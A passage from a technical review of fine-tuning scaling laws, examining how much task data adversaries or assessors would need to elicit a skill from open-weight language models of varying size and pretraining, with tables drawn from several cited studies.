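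This ambiguity doesn't affect ratios. The table gives the factor by which unlimited pretraining beyond the last checkpoint would reduce the required data. The factor, calculated here from the fitted values, is (1 + A · p^(−α) / G)^(1/β), and it is the same for every target loss.

| Dataset | G | β | Further cut from unlimited pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.570 | 0.123 | 1.2-fold |
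| Statistics textbook | 1.305 | 0.126 | 1.8-fold |
| Enron emails | 0.595 | 0.159 | 3.4-fold |
| House cat genome | 0.548 | 0.228 | 1.1-fold |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.166 | 0.059 | 40-fold |

Further pretraining can help little with the encyclopedia. It can still help a lot with mathematics, and there may be no limit to the improvement, since the 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0.00 to 0.17. A finding about one skill is therefore a poor guide to another, even on the same model.

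Barnett expected a large gap for the cat genome, because strings of genetic letters look nothing like the text in the pretraining data, but found one of the smallest. This is probably because the genome has little structure for the model to learn. Its irreducible loss is 2.677, the highest of the five. Barnett compares it to a list of random digits, where a model soon learns that the digits are random and then has nothing more to learn. G is measured in units of loss, so it is small whenever there is little to gain, whether or not pretraining has taught the model anything useful. An assessor who ranked skills by G could therefore put a skill that the model can't learn next to one that it has nearly learned.

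The floor is also very sensitive to the target and to the fit. Halving the distance between the target and E, from 1.2 to 0.6, raises the encyclopedia's floor 280-fold, to about 137,000 units. Varying β across its 95% interval, with everything else fixed, moves the original floor between about 155 and 2,800 units. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because the other constants would shift to compensate. E is also hard to estimate. When Barnett tried a version of the law without it, the prediction error on the encyclopedia changed only in the sixth decimal place.

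Barnett compared five candidate laws on the encyclopedia, but all five include a constant gap, so the comparison can't show that a law without one would do worse. The better evidence for a floor is the interval for the encyclopedia's G, from 2.34 to 3.05, which is well above zero. Even that evidence depends on assuming that pretraining's contribution follows a power law.

### Whether the floor falls as models grow

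Barnett speculated that larger models have smaller transfer gaps. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), who introduced the law in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, measured this relationship, though in image models. They pretrained image-recognition networks on computer-generated scenes and fine-tuned them on 1% of standard photograph collections, or between about 200 and 12,000 photographs.

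In two of their tasks they compared five networks of different depths, from 18 to 152 layers. The estimated gap shrank with size, roughly as a power law. If the same holds for language models, so that G = g · N^(−κ) for a model with N parameters, then the floor becomes

f_min = [g / (L − E)]^(1/β) · N^(−κ/β)

This is a power law in model size with no floor, much like the one Zhang and colleagues fitted. Both laws could then be right. A model of fixed size would reach a limit that more pretraining can't lower, and a larger model would have a lower limit.

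Mikami and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. They derive an upper bound on the error of a simple two-layer network, and widening the network can make the constant corresponding to the transfer gap as small as desired. But the theory assumes that pretraining and fine-tuning use the same type of task, which was not always true in their experiments. The measurements cover only five networks of one design, and the fitting was unstable enough that the team fixed one constant by hand.

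Their theory also helps explain why some scaling laws multiply their terms and others add them. If fine-tuning freezes part of the network, any error in the frozen part remains however much new data is used, and the two sources of error add up. If fine-tuning adjusts the whole network, training on new data can correct the old errors too, and the effects multiply. Whether there is a floor might therefore depend partly on how the adversary fine-tunes.

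Error bounds in learning theory often have the additive form m^(−α) + n^(−β), where m is the number of pretraining examples and n is the number of task examples. In *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026) object that the exponent on n in these bounds is the same however good the pretrained model is. They prove a bound in which that exponent improves with m, provided that a small added component can fit the pretrained model to the task and that better models need a simpler component. Even with unlimited pretraining, their bound on the error is still n^(−β). This can't establish a minimum number of task examples, because an upper bound on error shows only that a certain number is enough.

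Liew and Kato (2025) ran the most direct comparison of the competing laws in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*. They pretrained language models for different lengths of time, then trained them further on code or mathematics. For a model with 100 million parameters, they fitted each law to all but one of the results and used it to predict the one left out.

| Law | Error on code (thousandths) | Error on mathematics (thousandths) |
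|---|---|---|
| Additive | 3.91 | 7.44 |
| Multiplicative | 2.10 | 3.15 |
| Multiplicative with a gap, as in Barnett | 2.25 | 3.34 |
| Multiplicative with an interaction | 1.57 | 1.74 |

Adding a gap to the multiplicative law made its predictions slightly worse. Adding an interaction made them clearly better:

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens in the original pretraining and D₂ is the number in the second stage. As D₁ grows, the model starts from a lower loss, but the exponent on D₂ shrinks and each additional token helps less. The formula implies that the loss curves for different amounts of pretraining all cross at one value of D₂. A model with more pretraining needs fewer new tokens to reach a given loss below that value of D₂, but more above it.

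Someone with a small dataset would be on the side of the crossing where extra pretraining helps. But Liew and Kato studied second stages that typically run to billions of tokens, and they set aside fine-tuning on millions of tokens or fewer as harder to analyse. Their result is a good reason to doubt that the gap is constant in general, though it doesn't show what happens at 300 examples.

### When the requirement reaches zero

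A power law in D can't describe a model that already performs well with no fine-tuning. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024) report this problem in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*. They fine-tuned 30 models, from 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on between 200 and 1.6 million examples of translation, summarization and mixed instructions. The loss fell slowly on small datasets, then settled into the steeper, straight decline of a power law as the datasets grew. Earlier work, including the Python experiment, had mostly missed the slow part because its datasets were too large.

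Their law adds a term for what the model learned in pretraining:

L = B / (D_l + D^β) + E

The average fitting error fell from 0.036 to 0.007, with no more constants than the usual law has. The required data is then

D = [B / (L − E) − D_l]^(1/β)

which reaches zero as soon as D_l is at least B / (L − E). With invented values of β = 0.5 and B / (L − E) = 50, a model with D_l = 30 needs 400 examples, one with D_l = 40 needs 100, and one with D_l = 50 needs none.

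By then the model has the skill without any fine-tuning. Just before that point, the requirement can fall faster than any straight line on a logarithmic plot. The slow start also matters to assessors, because a model whose loss hardly moves after 200 examples may still be in the flat part of the curve, and a few thousand examples might lower the loss much more than the first results suggest.

Lin and colleagues fitted the law to each model separately, so it doesn't describe how D_l grows with scale. They also found that size poorly predicted which of the 30 models would do best after fine-tuning. The models differed in developer, design and pretraining data, so choosing among them is roughly like an adversary's choice of open-weight model.

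### Model size and data during pretraining

There are far more measurements for pretraining than for fine-tuning, and the question of how model size and data combine comes up there too. The standard law, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is additive:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pretraining tokens. Under this law, another billion tokens lowers the loss of a small model and a large model by the same amount. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., August 2026) showed that this is wrong across existing runs with 404 combinations of model size and data. It estimated the slopes of the loss directly, without assuming any law, and found that extra data generally helps larger models more.

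Their own law adds a single exponent:

L = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

The new law is the same as the Chinchilla law when k = 1, and when k is below 1, size and data reinforce each other. The Meta team got k between 0.31 and 0.45 on this set and on a second one of their own. In predictions for models larger than those in the fit, the average error fell from 1.48% to 0.47% on the first set and from 0.83% to 0.39% on the second. On code and on the original Chinchilla measurements, k was between 0.77 and 0.90 and the new law had a smaller advantage.

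This means that in pretraining, a larger model both starts ahead and gets more out of each additional token. But under the law, reaching a given loss still takes a minimum amount of data, however large the model. Using the average coefficients from Meta's own runs, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens reaches a loss of about 2.43. A model with 10 billion parameters would reach the same loss with about 25 billion tokens, and an infinitely large one would still need about 21 billion.

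*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a stricter law, in which the loss depends only on whichever of model size and data is the bottleneck. Once the model is large enough for its data, adding parameters brings negligible gains and the amount of data required stops falling. The measurements in *Skaling* fit such a sharp limit poorly, since larger models there keep improving, and improve more when they have more data.

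Neither law covers fine-tuning, where the model already has knowledge from other data. But *Skaling* shows a general difficulty in estimating E, the loss floor. On the 404 existing runs, the estimate fell from 0.45 under the Chinchilla law to 0.03 under the new one. Videau and colleagues don't conclude that the loss could fall nearly to zero, because none of their runs was large enough for it to flatten out. Until it does, a constant floor can't be distinguished from a slowly shrinking term.

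### Telling a floor from no floor

The simplest test for a particular skill is to fix the dataset at the size of the adversary's data budget and fine-tune a series of increasingly large models on it. The loss keeps falling towards E if there is no floor, and levels off at E + G · f^(−β) if the gap is constant. In Barnett's model, for example, the loss with 100 units of the fictional encyclopedia is about 2.02 at the last checkpoint, and further pretraining would not bring it below 2.00. The test avoids raising a small error in the loss to the power 1/β, which is the step that makes the other estimates so fragile.

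The models would have to cover a wide range of sizes to reveal a floor in the loss. Suppose the reducible loss is the sum of a constant floor and a part that shrinks with scale, which starts at ten times the floor and falls by a factor of about 3.2 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Four models, each ten times larger than the last, would then have reducible losses of 11, 4.2, 2.0 and 1.3 times the floor. A power law fitted to the first two would predict 1.6 for the third and 0.6 for the fourth. The difference at the third model could be mistaken for noise, and only the fourth would make the floor obvious. These four models span a thousandfold range of sizes, while the models that Zhang and colleagues compared spanned a sixteenfold range.

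Experiments also need to vary model size and pretraining data separately, because the amount of fine-tuning data needed may stop falling as one increases but keep falling as the other does. The Pythia series would allow this, since it includes training checkpoints for models of many sizes.

E is also hard to estimate for a rare skill, because researchers estimate it from large datasets, which by assumption nobody has. Measuring success on new problems avoids this, because the best possible score is known to be 100%.

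An assessor needs to know only whether success with the adversary's data budget keeps rising from one model size to the next or has levelled off below the dangerous level, not exactly where the floor is. Even a clear levelling off would apply only to models with similar pretraining data. When Mikami and colleagues varied the lighting, backgrounds and number of objects in their computer-generated scenes, the transfer gap shrank without any change in network size. Adding surface textures to the objects widened the gap.

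## Why larger models need fewer examples, and where the pattern breaks

Most fine-tuning scaling laws so far predict loss, which can fall without the model getting better at the task. Reinforcement learning experiments usually measure how many problems the model solves, which is closer to what an adversary cares about. In these experiments, larger models also improve more from the same examples, at least in mathematics. One plausible reason is that larger models retain more of the information that appears rarely in pretraining data. More pretraining also helps, but with diminishing returns, and some small models performed worse after fine-tuning when they had been pretrained for longer.

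### Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune 63 models on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The models came from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 family, in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The team ran each configuration three times and tested the models on 500 problems not used in training.

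The results followed the law

log L = −k(N) · log D + E(N), with k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

L is the share of test problems that the model gets wrong, D is the number of training problems and N is the number of parameters. E(N) sets the height of the curve, and k(N) sets its slope, which is how much adding training problems helps. The slope cannot exceed K_max, and a model with N₀ parameters has a slope of half K_max.

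The team fitted the law to base models of up to 32 billion parameters and found a K_max of 0.163 and an N₀ of 17 billion. The last two columns below follow from those values.

| Parameters | k | Fall in the failure rate from ten times the problems | Increase in problems needed to halve the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | Beyond any possible dataset |
| 7 billion | 0.048 | 10% | 2 million-fold |
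| 32 billion | 0.106 | 22% | 670-fold |
| 72 billion | 0.132 | 26% | 190-fold |
| Unlimited | 0.163 | 31% | 70-fold |

This fit predicted the slope of the 72-billion-parameter model well. The gains from size shrink beyond 32 billion parameters, but only one of the seven models is larger, so the position of the ceiling is uncertain. Across the team's four fits to the Qwen data, K_max ranged from 0.133 to 0.163 and N₀ from 11.5 to 27.2 billion. The formula assumes a ceiling, so a good fit is weak evidence that there is one.

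In the Python experiment, the curves of large and small models were parallel, so the larger model started ahead but did not learn faster. Here the larger model's curve is also steeper, partly because the law gives more weight to the same percentage-point gain when fewer failures remain.

An alternative law in the appendix avoids this problem. It gives each model a maximum improvement in percentage points and the number of problems it needs to get halfway there. The maximum was 7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 19 for 7 billion, 25 for 14 billion, 33 for 32 billion and 31 for 72 billion. The halfway number varied between about 3,600 and 5,900 problems, with no steady trend. Larger models therefore learned more in total, but didn't get halfway to their own maximum any sooner. They would still need fewer problems to gain, say, ten points, because ten points is a smaller share of their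 maximum. These estimates are rough because they use only the first 30% of each training run.

Using the main law to estimate how much data is needed is as sensitive to small errors as it was for loss. Solving for D means raising the failure rate to the power 1/k, and 1/k is about 21 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Repeated runs of that model typically differed by about 2% in failure rate, which changes the estimated number of problems by roughly 50%. The team also sorted the problems from easy to hard, so the first thousand a model saw were the easiest. An adversary whose few examples are all difficult might get a different curve.

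Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on four models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The same law fitted closely, and they concluded that the optimisation process, rather than the particular base model, governs how performance scales. This seems right for the shape of the law, although a curve this flexible can easily fit four sizes. But the gain from more data differs between models. The fitted values imply that ten times as many problems would cut failures by about 16% for the largest Llama model and 22% for the instruction-tuned Qwen model of nearly the same size.

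The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was at first ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one when both used the same amount of computation, because a smaller model can take more training steps with that amount.

Someone with few problems can train on each one many times. The team kept the total number of presentations constant and varied how many distinct problems they came from. Using each problem up to 25 times did not significantly reduce performance, but at 100 times the model overfitted, meaning it did well on the training problems at the expense of new ones. At 25 uses each, 2,000 problems would be roughly as useful as 50,000 used once. An assessor who trains on each problem only once could therefore greatly overestimate how many problems are needed.

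Training on mathematics problems improved scores on four mathematics tests outside the training set, but it barely changed scores on programming and science questions, and some of the larger models became worse at logic puzzles. A large supply of mathematics problems would therefore be a poor substitute for scarce examples of another skill. The study did not cover models above 72 billion parameters or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

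### A hundred examples and one small model

In *Learning from Less*, Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) used much smaller datasets, fine-tuning one model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning on 100, 200 or 500 problems. A program generated the problems, which involved counting numbers that meet certain conditions, analysing networks of points and lines, and tracking objects that move around a grid.

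The team had ten other models attempt every problem, and called a problem easy if at least 67% of them solved it. One set of training runs used only easy problems and the other used equal shares of easy, medium and hard ones. The team tested all runs on a mixture of difficulties. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Task and type of training problem | Before training | 100 problems | 200 problems | 500 problems |
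|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3 | 21.9 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3 | 44.2 | 43.4 | 35.5 |
| Networks, easy | 29.4 | 33.3 | 32.9 | 36.5 |
| Networks, mixed | 29.4 | 29.1 | 32.7 | 34.0 |
| Grid, easy | 26.1 | 49.9 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Grid, mixed | 26.1 | 56.6 | 54.3 | 55.7 |

Training on 100 mixed problems more than doubled accuracy on the grid task. On counting, it worked as well as training on 500 easy ones, which Bauer and colleagues describe as a fivefold gain in sample efficiency. That figure is uncertain because each configuration had only one run, and with 200 test questions, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 3.5 points. The score for 200 easy problems is only about four points lower, so the true factor could easily be nearer two. On the network task, the easy problems worked better than the mixed ones.

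More data sometimes made the model worse, probably because every run on a given task had the same number of training steps. Each problem in a 500-problem run therefore got a fifth as much training as each problem in a 100-problem run. With mixed counting problems, accuracy on validation data was still rising when training stopped. The run on 100 easy counting problems failed because its updates became unstable halfway through, and the model ended up worse than it had started.

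On the network task, most of the model's answers during training were unreadable, often because it reached the 2,048-token limit before finishing. Raising the limit might have changed the results more than adding problems. Because the study used one model, it can't show whether a larger one would need fewer problems. It does show that the number of problems a model appears to need depends heavily on which problems the experimenter chooses and how long training lasts, so a comparison between model sizes has to hold both constant.

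### How a larger model keeps a rare skill

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible mechanism for the advantage of size. The paper studies training on a mixture of tasks, some much rarer than others, as in pretraining.

Their simplest model is a small network that learns a mixture of regression tasks, in which it must predict some numbers from others. Each task consists of several features, patterns that contribute to the right answer, and some contribute more than others. A network of width N has room for N features in total, across all tasks. The team defines the utility of a feature as

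utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

and proves that the network with the lowest average loss keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the features of each task have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying each strength by the task's share of the data gives utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038 for the first five features of the common task, and 0.05 and 0.0125 for the first two of the rare task. A network of width four represents only features of the common task. A network needs a width of five to include the rare task's first feature and a width of ten to include its second.

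More data from the same mixture wouldn't help the network of width four, because learning anything about the rare task would mean replacing a common feature worth 0.059 with a rare one worth 0.05. Yet the network has plenty of room to learn the rare task's main features if it trains on that task alone. In the team's own experiment with 32 tasks, narrow networks still did badly on the rare ones after 100,000 training steps, and up to ten times more training did not improve the loss.

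The rare feature also has to survive from one appearance of its task to the next. When a batch with rare examples arrives, the parameters shift towards the rare feature. The following batches contain only common tasks, and how far they shift the parameters depends on how much of those tasks the network has yet to learn. The team shows that the size of this shift is at most

2 · √(u₁ · δ)

where u₁ is the highest utility of any common feature and δ is the part of the common tasks that the network does not yet capture. A narrow network always has a large δ, so the common tasks keep overwriting whatever it learned about the rare one. A wide network soon learns nearly all of the common tasks. Its δ is then small, the updates are weak, and the next rare batch can build on what the last one left.

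To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so that the total stayed the same. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost nearly all of it by the next. Wide networks kept more and accumulated it over training.

They then looked for the same pattern in language models. They pretrained five versions of OLMo, a model with openly published training code and data, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. The versions had between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. Into the text they inserted two invented tasks, whose items each consisted of two symbols from a set of 100, followed by an answer. One task was to compare the symbols according to a hidden order. The other was modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. Each task had 10,000 items, half of them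 for testing. They varied how often the items appeared in training, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies. They also did better on the test items, so they had not merely memorised the training items. For addition, only the larger models learned the general rule, and only at the higher frequencies. When the team supplied the same number of comparison items in larger, less frequent groups, the model learned the task less well.

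The team also used cosine similarity to measure whether ordinary text interfered with the neurons that mattered most for the comparison task. Cosine similarity is 1 for two updates in the same direction and 0 for two unrelated ones. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity between updates from ordinary text and updates from the task averaged less than 0.0001, with a spread of 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10 with a spread of 0.09, so ordinary text kept disturbing the same neurons in varying directions.

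### Learning faster and learning more

Huang and colleagues stress that larger models can have an advantage beyond better sample efficiency. In some cases, a smaller model could reach the same loss as a larger one but would need more data. In others, it would never reach that loss, even with unlimited data from the same mixture.

Their argument for the second case starts from the Chinchilla law. Unlimited data removes the term B/D^β but leaves A/N^α, which depends only on model size. If A/N^α for the small model is greater than the sum of both terms for the large one, more data can't close the gap. They acknowledge that such laws may not hold in the limit, and use this one only to motivate the regression experiments.

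The condition "from the same mixture" matters because fine-tuning changes the mixture. A task that made up one in a million pretraining examples becomes the whole dataset, with no more common tasks to overwrite what the model learns. A small model can therefore learn from fine-tuning what it could never learn from pretraining. For this reason, the team chose tasks that every network could learn in isolation, and it suggests that making a task more frequent may sometimes be cheaper than building a larger model.

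The researchers did not fine-tune their models, so their results don't directly show that a larger model needs fewer examples. But that would make sense, because a large model that has kept half the features of a rare skill has only the other half left to learn. It would also fit the evidence that the transfer gap is smaller in larger models, because more parameters would help a model that has no room for the rare features, while more pretraining would not.

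Retention alone would give a larger model no advantage on a skill absent from pretraining. However, size seems to help even with skills that models get little practice in from ordinary text. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, trained models to choose the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. The proofs used invented words, and the team gradually increased how many steps ahead the model had to look. For three Pythia models pretrained on the same data, the fitted limits were 51 steps at 410 million parameters, 82 at 1.4 billion and 235 at 2.8 billion.

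Pretraining also helped. With the same computation, the 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 63 steps starting from its pretrained parameters and 23 starting from random ones. A program could generate as many examples as the team wanted, so these numbers measure how far each model could get, not how few examples it needed. The limits are also extrapolated from curves that were still rising.

### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning worse

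*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports cases where a stronger pretrained model is not a better starting point, contrary to what the evidence so far suggests. The researchers took copies of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, copies with more pretraining always performed better. After fine-tuning, though, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of the copy trained on 1.5 trillion.

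They call this catastrophic overtraining, and they attribute it to parameters becoming more fragile as pretraining goes on. In their tests, adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, so it can undo some of what the model knew. More pretraining keeps improving the model, but at some point the extra damage from fine-tuning exceeds the improvement.

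For a simple two-layer linear network, they prove that this must eventually happen if the noise is large enough. Pretraining picks up the strongest features first. When the network learns one more feature, of strength σ, its loss after the noise changes by at least

(2dγ² − σ) · σ

where d is the number of dimensions and γ is the size of the noise. Once the next feature is weaker than 2dγ², learning it makes the disturbed network worse.

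A lower learning rate can limit the damage, but it may also stop the model from learning the new task properly. The team examined this trade-off in models with 15 to 90 million parameters, which they pretrained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. For the 30-million-parameter models, they used the learning rate that gave the best result on each of six fine-tuning tasks. With enough pretraining, these models did worse on the fine-tuning task itself in two of the six cases and lost more of their general ability in four.

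An adversary who wants a single skill has less reason to worry about the second of these harms. Ossification, by contrast, concerns small pretrained models that fail to make full use of a large new dataset. Springer and colleagues also measured performance after fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, not the number of examples needed to reach a target. A lower final score suggests that a model would need more examples, but they didn't test this.

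The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no overtraining with up to 3 trillion tokens, but larger models may not be immune. It was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the small model ran into trouble at around 2,500. The larger model would have needed some 17 trillion tokens to reach that ratio. Meta's Llama-3-8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, comes fairly close. A model with a trillion parameters would need 2,500 trillion, far more than the tens of trillions that developers now use.

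### Later tests of overtraining

The copies of OLMo-1B came from a single training run in which the learning rate gradually decreased, so the later copies had trained at lower rates as well as on more tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this decrease is an important cause because it leaves a model in a sharper position, where its loss rises more steeply when the parameters move.

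Rofin and colleagues' best evidence comes from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Forgetting during fine-tuning jumped just when the rate began to fall. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they did not study how well the models did on new examples of the fine-tuning task.

The learning rate is probably not the whole explanation. In the controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues, every model's learning rate fell to zero, but the models with more pretraining were still more fragile. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a 60-million-parameter model trained in the usual way also became more sensitive as they increased its pretraining from 12 to 192 billion tokens.

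They also reduced this forgetting with a training method that looks for parameters at which the loss stays low even after a small disturbance. Fine-tuning the 60-million-parameter model on code raised its loss on general text by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining, but by only 0.1 after pretraining with the new method, at the same loss on code. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, using the method for the last 50 billion tokens of training reduced forgetting by 31%.

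Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tried never lowering the learning rate during pretraining. Their 8-billion-parameter model ended pretraining with a loss 0.127 higher than under the best conventional schedule, but after fine-tuning it scored 1.1 points higher on average than the best conventionally trained model. For a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, the loss was 0.048 higher and the final score 0.7 points higher. The gains in score were small, but they appeared in every setting the team tried.

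### Enough pretraining for a larger model to pay off

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, avoided the problem of unfinished training by pretraining more than 100 separate models and completing the learning-rate schedule for each. They then trained the models further on mathematical text and fine-tuned them on 100,000 worked solutions. For models with 1 billion parameters, accuracy under a majority vote of 16 answers rose from 8% with 20 billion tokens of pretraining to 15% with 80 billion, but only to 17% with 320 billion. Some scores on tasks outside mathematics fell after 160 billion tokens. In mathematics, more pretraining eventually helped little but did no clear harm, although these models had far fewer tokens per parameter than OLMo-1B.

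Their comparison of two model sizes is more informative. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems each model solved with a single answer.

| Model and pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | 12.1 | 18.0 |
| 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens | 11.3 | 15.7 |
| 1 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 12.8 | 17.5 |
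| 4 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 22.0 | 27.8 |
| 1 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 14.1 | 20.1 |

When both were pretrained on 80 billion tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model did no better than the 1-billion-parameter model. With 160 billion tokens, the larger model solved far more problems after the same fine-tuning. Computation is a poor measure of scale here, because the 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 320 billion tokens did better than the 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on 80 billion, although both used about the same amount of computation for pretraining.

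Qi and colleagues conclude that size helps once pretraining reaches saturation, which they put at 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. This doesn't quite fit their results, because the larger model's performance jumped at only 40 tokens per parameter. The jump is also surprisingly sudden, so the experiment would be worth repeating with more token counts in between.

### Parameters, tokens or loss

When researchers say that required data falls with scale, they may mean more parameters, more pretraining tokens or a lower pretraining loss. The evidence is strongest for parameters, if the models belong to the same family and have had enough pretraining. The Pythia models differed mainly in size, and the larger ones could learn to look further ahead. In the Qwen2.5 family, larger models improved more from the same mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues found that increasing model size reduced loss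 after fine-tuning more than adding pretraining data did.

Parameter count is much less useful for comparing models from different families. In the proof experiment, Qwen3-0.6B learned to look 256 steps ahead, beyond the fitted limit for a Pythia model more than four times its size, though the two followed somewhat different training schedules. The largest Llama and Qwen2.5 models were nearly the same size but learned from mathematics problems at different rates. At least one series of models went against the size trend when researchers trained it towards harmful behaviour.

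More pretraining tokens clearly help a model that has had few. Barnett's transfer gap and the results of Qi and colleagues both suggest that the benefit shrinks as a fixed-size model gets more tokens, and at extreme ratios of tokens to parameters, more tokens may hurt. But an assessor can't ignore token count, because it also determines whether additional parameters help.

Pretraining loss combines model size and data in one number, but it can't be the only thing that matters in fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues found that models with equal pretraining loss could forget very different amounts during fine-tuning. Yano and colleagues found that models trained at a constant learning rate had a worse pretraining loss but did better after fine-tuning. Loss may still predict the number of examples needed well enough for models trained by the same recipe, since changing the learning-rate schedule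 moved the final scores by only about a point.

None of these experiments compared how many examples models of different sizes but equal pretraining loss need to reach the same success rate. That comparison would show whether size helps in itself or only by lowering the loss. A rough version could compare a late Pythia checkpoint of a small model with an early checkpoint of a large one. Those checkpoints would be at different points in their learning-rate schedules, so a careful version would need separate pretraining runs that each finish their schedule.

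## Drawing out a skill and teaching a new one

If a model can perform a task after fine-tuning on 50 examples, it may already have had the skill. It may instead have had the component skills and needed only to learn how to combine them, or the task may be simple enough to learn from scratch with 50 examples.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) shows how hard it is to distinguish drawing out a skill from teaching a new one. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models on as few as 29 step-by-step reasoning traces from another model, DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter model became substantially better at reasoning. The models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, even though their validation loss fell. The larger model also improved when the team trained only 0.03% as many parameters, so its advantage wasn't simply more capacity to store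 what it was taught.

The researchers suggest that general reasoning may already be partly latent in larger models. That is plausible, but 29 traces can contain a lot of text, and a model that already knew each kind of step could have learned from the traces how to combine the steps in sequence.

### A format, a language and an invented rule

Suppose a model can add, but a test accepts only answers of the form "The answer is 12". One or two examples will teach the model the format, and its arithmetic doesn't have to change.

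A model needs very little information to learn one format, but much more to learn to follow any formatting instruction it is given. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured the information needed to adapt a model as the length of the shortest program they could find that reaches a given score with the model's help. Most of the program is compressed training examples, added parameters or a prompt. On a test of whether answers follow explicit instructions, the best scores took slightly more than 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes.

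A model that works mostly in English may seldom use the French it knows. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised the English-to-French translation score of Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 with a program of 3,992 bits, about 500 bytes. That is too small to hold a French dictionary, so the model must have learned its French in pretraining. If a language were missing from the pretraining data, the model would have to learn the vocabulary from the fine-tuning examples.

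A secret ranking of 100 made-up symbols is an example of an invented rule system. Identifying one of the 100! possible rankings takes log₂(100!), or about 525, bits. If each example gives the answer to one comparison, it supplies at most one bit. A model of any size would therefore need at least about 525 comparisons on average to learn the ranking exactly, though it could do well on most new comparisons with fewer. Scale can't remove this requirement because the ranking is arbitrary and pretraining provides no information about it.

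An invented rule made of familiar parts takes much less data to teach. If a rule applies three operations in a row, each from a list of 20 that the model knows, there are 8,000 possible rules, and picking one takes 13 bits. A single example with a long enough answer might be enough to teach it. The model learns a rule it didn't have before, yet it needs about as little data as it does for the arithmetic format. So if a skill takes little data to teach, it doesn't consist largely of arbitrary new facts, but the model may still have lacked part of it before fine-tuning.

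### Counting the information a model absorbs

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how much a model takes from its training data. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed on how to train it. Both have the same list of problems, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob as follows.

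1. Alice uses the model's predictions to encode the first correct answer, which takes as many bits as the model's loss on it.
2. Both of them train their copy on the answer, so the copies stay identical, and Alice encodes the next answer with the updated model.
3. After the last answer, they add up all the bits sent. A model that learns quickly makes the later answers cheap.
4. They go on training on the same answers for as long as it helps, then measure the final model's average loss on new problems.

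The excess description length, or EDL, is the cost of sending *n* answers while learning, minus what *n* new answers would cost under the final model:

EDL = (total bits sent) − *n* × (final loss on new problems)

Suppose encoding four answers takes 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits, or 7 in total. If the final model needs half a bit for each new answer, four new answers would take 2 bits, so the EDL is 5 bits. Donoway and colleagues interpret this difference as the generalizable information that training has moved from the data into the model's parameters. If the answers are random, the model may memorise them, but new answers take as many bits as they did before training, and the expected EDL is zero.

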